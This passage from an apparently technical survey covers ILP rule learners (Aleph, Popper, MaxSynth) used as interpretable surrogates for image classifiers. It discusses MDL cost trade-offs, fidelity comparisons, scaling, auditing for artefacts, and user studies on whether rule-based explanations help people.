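The permitted predicates also affect the length of a rule. In CoReX's notation, the rule about the spout and the handle needs one condition. With the predicates from the Picasso experiment, it would need five: two to say that the image contains two parts, two to name them and one for the relation. The reader has to understand roughly the same content either way, so literal counts are comparable only between theories that use the same predicates. Limiting the predicates to a few that experts know makes the rules easier to read, but it also limits the theory to what those predicates can express.

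Users can also decide how many errors to accept. They can let each of Aleph's rules cover some negative examples, or require each rule to cover a minimum number of positive ones. This minimum removes rules that cover only one or two images.

### Exact covering and minimum description length

By default, Aleph adds rules or bare facts until the theory covers every positive example, so one unusual label can lengthen the theory. Zhang and colleagues describe ILP results as very sensitive to noise. Hocquette, Niskanen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning MDL Logic Programs from Noisy Data*, call this common criticism unfounded, since most ILP systems can tolerate some errors. In their view, the problem is instead that the older, tolerant systems choose one rule at a time and may miss the best theory overall, while most newer systems that guarantee the smallest theory require a perfect fit.

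Popper is one of these newer systems. It generates a small candidate theory, tests it on the examples, and uses failures to narrow the search. If a rule covers a negative example, for instance, every more general rule does too, so Popper can skip them all. It then combines the promising candidates into a larger theory. In its original form, Popper keeps only candidates that cover no negative examples. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2021) introduced a tolerant version, but according to Hocquette and colleagues it can learn only a few small rules. Their own version, MaxSynth, also keeps candidates that make errors, and looks for the combination with the lowest value of

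cost = literals + false negatives + false positives.

For a surrogate, a false negative is an input that the network gives the label but that satisfies no rule, and a false positive is an input that satisfies a rule but doesn't get the label from the network. The formula follows *minimum description length* (MDL), which favours the theory that gives the shortest description of the data, counting both the theory and a list of its exceptions.

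Suppose a network labels 100 of 200 images teapots. One theory has two rules:

```
teapot(A) :- right_of(A, spout, handle).
teapot(A) :- has(A, lid), has(A, handle).
```

These rules miss 6 of the network's teapots and wrongly cover 3 other images. A second theory has twelve rules of three literals each and no disagreements with the network.

| | Two rules | Twelve rules |
|---|---|---|
| Literals | 5 | 36 |
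| False negatives | 6 | 0 |
| False positives | 3 | 0 |
| Fidelity on these images | 95.5% | 100% |
| MDL cost | 14 | 36 |

The two-rule theory wins easily, but only because the formula gives one disagreement the same weight as one extra literal. Hocquette and colleagues note that users can weight the three terms differently. If each disagreement counts three times, the short theory's total is 5 + 27 = 32 and it still wins. If each counts four times, its total is 41 and it loses. In *Efficient rule induction by ignoring pointless rules*, Cropper and Cerna (2025) minimise errors first and consider length only to break ties, which would also select the twelve rules.

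MDL works badly when there are few positive examples. With equal weights, a theory's score is its number of literals plus its number of errors, and the lowest score wins. A theory with no rules has no literals and misses every positive example, so its score equals the number of positive examples. LIME-Aleph had only three positive examples when it learned that a green block must be to the left of a blue one. The full rule has six literals and makes no errors, so it scores 6, while the empty theory scores 3, and MDL would reject the correct rule. Counting each error three times would raise the empty theory's score to 9 and leave the rule's at 6. Local surrogates often have this few positive examples, so their users should be careful with the default weights.

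*An Empirical Comparison of Cost Functions in Inductive Logic Programming* (Hocquette and Cropper, 2026) compares seven cost functions on more than 1,000 tasks from over 20 domains. None was always best. Minimising training errors and minimising description length gave the best overall results on new examples, although the latter performed poorly when there were few positive examples. Minimising the size of a theory sometimes improved its performance on new examples and sometimes made it worse. A user therefore can't assume that the shorter of two surrogates will perform better on new images.

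*Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) uses a related, probabilistic objective. This objective performed about as well as MDL on noisy data, needed fewer examples, and did better when one class was much larger than the other. It could help with networks that rarely give the label of interest, such as the wheel rim inspection network that rejected only 20 rims in 1,000.

A surrogate should reproduce the network's mistakes, so an exception that a noise-tolerant learner ignores may be the network's actual behaviour rather than an error in the facts.

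### Aleph and Popper on the same images

The table compares the theories Finzel and colleagues obtained from Aleph and from Popper's two search orders. Each Popper run had up to 30 minutes. Each cell gives the number of concepts in the theory, then its fidelity.

| Images and target class | Aleph | Popper, concepts first | Popper, relations first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picasso, training | 44; 98.60% | 3; 87.45% | 193; 86.63% |
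| Picasso, test | 31; 99.80% | 9; 89.00% | 296; 84.60% |
| Adience, training, female | 10; 100% | 2; 99.75% | 286; 99.75% |
| Adience, training, male | 9; 100% | 2; 100% | 390; 100% |
| Adience, test, female | 10; 99.75% | 3; 100% | 376; 99.50% |
| Adience, test, male | 6; 99.75% | 3; 100% | 404; 99.75% |
| Teapots against vases | 10; 99.70% | 3; 100% | 370; 100% |
| Vases against teapots | 13; 99.70% | 3; 99.70% | 414; 88.52% |
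| PathMNIST, training | 6; 100% | 3; 100% | 176; 100% |
| PathMNIST, test | 7; 99.80% | 3; 100% | 284; 99.40% |

The trade-off between fidelity and short rules is clear on the Picasso faces, where Popper's smaller theories have much lower fidelity than Aleph's. It almost disappears on the other datasets. With concepts first, Popper needed 2 or 3 concepts where Aleph used 6 to 13, and the two systems' fidelity never differed by more than one image. Aleph's theories for these datasets therefore used more concepts than necessary.

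Changing the search order mattered much more than changing the system. With relations first, Popper's theories contained 33 to 195 times as many concepts as with concepts first, and their fidelity was never higher. A long theory can therefore result from a search that ran out of time or started in an unhelpful place, not only from a complicated network.

Popper's best results are also somewhat suspect. On the Adience test images, it used three concepts to match all 400 of the network's labels, including the 57 the network got wrong. Three visible features are unlikely to predict so many mistakes, so the relevance signs may contain part of the network's output.

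### How far current systems scale

The number of possible rules grows quickly with the number of concepts. The background knowledge for the teapots contains 498 concepts, which form 498 × 497 = 247,506 ordered pairs. CoReX has more than 20 relations between two concepts, so there are about five million possible rules with a single relation, even without the relevance signs. These rules can be combined into more than ten trillion two-rule theories.

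No system checks them all. Aleph considers only conditions that are true of the example it starts from, while Popper rules out groups of candidates at once. Cropper, Cerna and Järvisalo (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking for Inductive Logic Programming*, reduce the search by skipping rules that are logically equivalent to others. For example, renaming the variables in the rule about the nose and the mouth produces a rule with the same meaning. Cropper and Cerna skip rules that contain a redundant condition or cannot exclude negative examples. On the Picasso faces, a rule that only requires a nose would exclude no negative examples, because the scrambled faces all have noses too.

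Hocquette and colleagues report that their noise-tolerant constraints reduced learning times by up to 99%, and that MaxSynth could handle about 30% noise. But theories with many rules and many literals are still hard to learn. Cropper and Hocquette (2023) call them a major challenge in *Learning Logic Programs by Combining Programs*, and address it by learning small programs and joining them.

Joining rules works less well when they are recursive. In the family tree from the first section, the rule that a parent is an ancestor covers only parents, and the recursive rule covers nobody on its own. Together they also cover grandparents and great-grandparents. MaxSynth cannot compute what recursive rules cover by adding up their separate coverage, so it leaves them out of the combining step and has to find a recursive theory as a whole.

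Surrogates for image classifiers have so far been small in scale. Aleph learned from 100 images in the Picasso experiment by Rabold and colleagues and from at most 500 in CoReX, always with two classes. A surrogate for a standard ImageNet network, which has 1,000 classes, would need either a separate theory for each class or a choice of which classes to contrast. Faster search would help with this but would not supply missing predicates or correct a faulty detector.

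### When a shorter theory hides the finding

The best rule length also depends on what the reader wants to know. When Finzel and colleagues excluded the border artefact in the Adience photographs from Aleph's rules, the new rules no longer covered the outlier, but fidelity was otherwise unchanged.

They consider this a good result because the surrogate found other concepts that represented the class equally well. The result is useful for someone who wants to know what usually goes with the label "female" in these photographs. For an auditor, though, the artefact was the important finding. The network may still respond to it, but it no longer appears in the revised rules, and the only remaining trace is one image that the rules don't cover.

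MDL can remove such a rule automatically. A two-literal rule needed for only one image adds 2 to the MDL score and prevents one error, so a theory without it has a lower score. An auditor can keep the rule by giving errors a weight of at least 3. It would also help to learn both a short theory and an exact one, then examine the images on which they disagree. In the border example, that comparison would identify the outlier.

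Someone who mainly wants to predict the network's labels can learn several theories with different error weights, measure each one's fidelity on new images, and use the shortest that is accurate enough. If the theory is meant as a description, a few exceptions may be acceptable as long as the user reports how many there are.

Finzel and colleagues also suggest trying a constraint on the surrogate before masking the concept in the network, because masking affects every image. This is an easy way to see which other rules are available, but it does not show how the masked network would behave. Finzel adds that constraints from users need quality control because they can introduce new biases.

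### What people do with the rules

Counting literals measures a theory's readability only roughly. Finzel cites a review of 8,254 papers on explainable AI, fewer than 1% of which tested explainability with people.

For CoReX, Finzel and colleagues recruited four raters with backgrounds in ornithology and birding. The networks separated pairs of similar species, such as Brewer's and vesper sparrows from fox and song sparrows. The raters ranked four kinds of explanation by how useful they were for telling the birds apart: a heatmap, a rule in words, both together, and the official species description.

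The combined explanations scored higher than heatmaps or rules alone, but raters agreed more on the sparrow items than on the blackbird items. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for random ratings, was 0.70 for the 32 sparrow items, 0.18 for the 32 blackbird items, and 0.44 across all 64. The evidence for a shared preference is therefore weak for blackbirds.

The official descriptions also scored highly, although they did not come from the network. The ratings therefore reflect how well an explanation helps people distinguish birds, and do not show whether it helps them understand or predict the network. An explanation that matched expert knowledge but misdescribed the network could have scored just as well.

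Rabold, Siebers and Schmid tested other combinations in a 2022 study, which Rabold describes in his dissertation. One part used family relationships and the other used drawings of arches. Participants saw rules in words, examples of a concept, *near misses* and *far misses*. A near miss falls just outside the concept, such as a grandmother for "grandfather", while a far miss is quite different. Participants rated how much each of the four helped them on a five-point scale.

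| Domain | What participants wanted to understand | Rule | Example | Near miss | Far miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | the general concept | 4.97 | 4.52 | 2.93 | 2.19 |
| Family | a particular example | 4.14 | 4.70 | 2.49 | 2.37 |
| Family | what the concept excludes | 2.95 | 2.62 | 4.30 | 3.67 |
| Arches | the general concept | 4.45 | 4.70 | 2.70 | 2.36 |
| Arches | a particular example | 4.56 | 4.27 | 2.74 | 2.38 |
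| Arches | what the concept excludes | 3.25 | 2.73 | 3.95 | 3.82 |

Rules helped with the concept itself but much less with what it excludes. When participants chose between pairs of explanations for the family relationships, they most often preferred a rule with an example (32% of choices). For the arches, they slightly preferred an example with a near miss (27%) to a rule with an example (25%). This suggests showing a surrogate's rules together with images, including one that narrowly fails the rule, such as a Picasso face with the nose and mouth swapped. But the concepts in this study were already known and no network was involved, so it too doesn't show whether such explanations help people understand a network.

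Preferences can also differ from performance. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Suffice for Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, measure the benefit of an explanation as

benefit = average score of people given the explanation − average score of people who learn from examples alone.

Both groups are tested on new cases. Machine learning is *ultra-strong* if the benefit is reliably above zero.

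Muggleton and colleagues met this standard for relational concepts in 2018. Their participants could not work out a concept from examples alone but could apply the definition that an ILP system had learned. In a 2021 study of simple games, a team led by Lun Ai found that machine-learned rules helped people when they were simple enough to learn and carry out, but rules that were too demanding left people worse off than those who had learned on their own. Length therefore matters, although a short recursive rule can be harder to apply than a longer list of plain conditions.

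The 2025 study tested whether language models could make learned programs easier to understand. An ILP system learned to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit by choosing the test that would divide the possible faults most evenly. Several language models described the program, another model summarised their descriptions, and further models judged the results. This procedure, called LENS, produced explanations that scored higher than the handwritten templates from earlier studies.

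People who read these explanations nevertheless did no better than people who learned from examples alone. Short texts by experts may have helped participants who were already doing well, but Ai and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory. The models, including DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are old by current standards, and newer ones may write more helpful explanations. The study is still a good reason to test whether people learn from an explanation, even when it scores highly.

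The same measure would suit ILP surrogates. One group would see images with the network's labels, and another would also see the rules. Both groups would then predict the network's labels for new images, including some that the network gets wrong. If the first group predicted 70% of the labels correctly and the second 82%, the benefit of the rules would be 12 percentage points. Neither the bird study nor the near-miss study measured this.

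### Replacing the network with the rules

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in a 2019 article that people should use a model they can understand from the start for important decisions, rather than try to explain an opaque one. An explanation that matched the opaque model completely would make that model unnecessary, while any other explanation is wrong about some decisions, and the user may not know which ones. Rudin also disputed the assumption that interpretable models must be less accurate.

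One reply is that many ILP surrogates cannot run on their own because, as in Finzel's definition, they do not work on the original data. CoReX, for instance, needs the network's output and the relevance of its filters before it can produce facts about an image. Even if its rules matched every label, they could not be applied without the network.

The reply is weaker for the Picasso surrogate. Its detectors need the network only up to the layers they read, so the detectors and rules could replace all the later layers. On the Picasso test images, this would change fewer than 1% of the labels. The result would be easier to understand than the original network, but the layers that find noses and mouths would still be opaque.

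The reply hardly applies to deep relational machines, because an ILP system can learn from the same logical inputs without a network. A user with data like this should first learn rules from the true classes and compare their accuracy with the network's. If the rules do about as well, there is a strong case for following Rudin's advice. For images, converting the input to symbols loses information, which remains a reason to keep the network.

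Even where the network has to stay, its surrogate can be wrong about it, so this reply does not answer Rudin's concern about unfaithful explanations. Treating the rules as hypotheses and testing them on the network helps. Auditors also often have to examine a network that somebody else has already chosen and deployed. They can recommend replacing it, but they still need to find out what it does.
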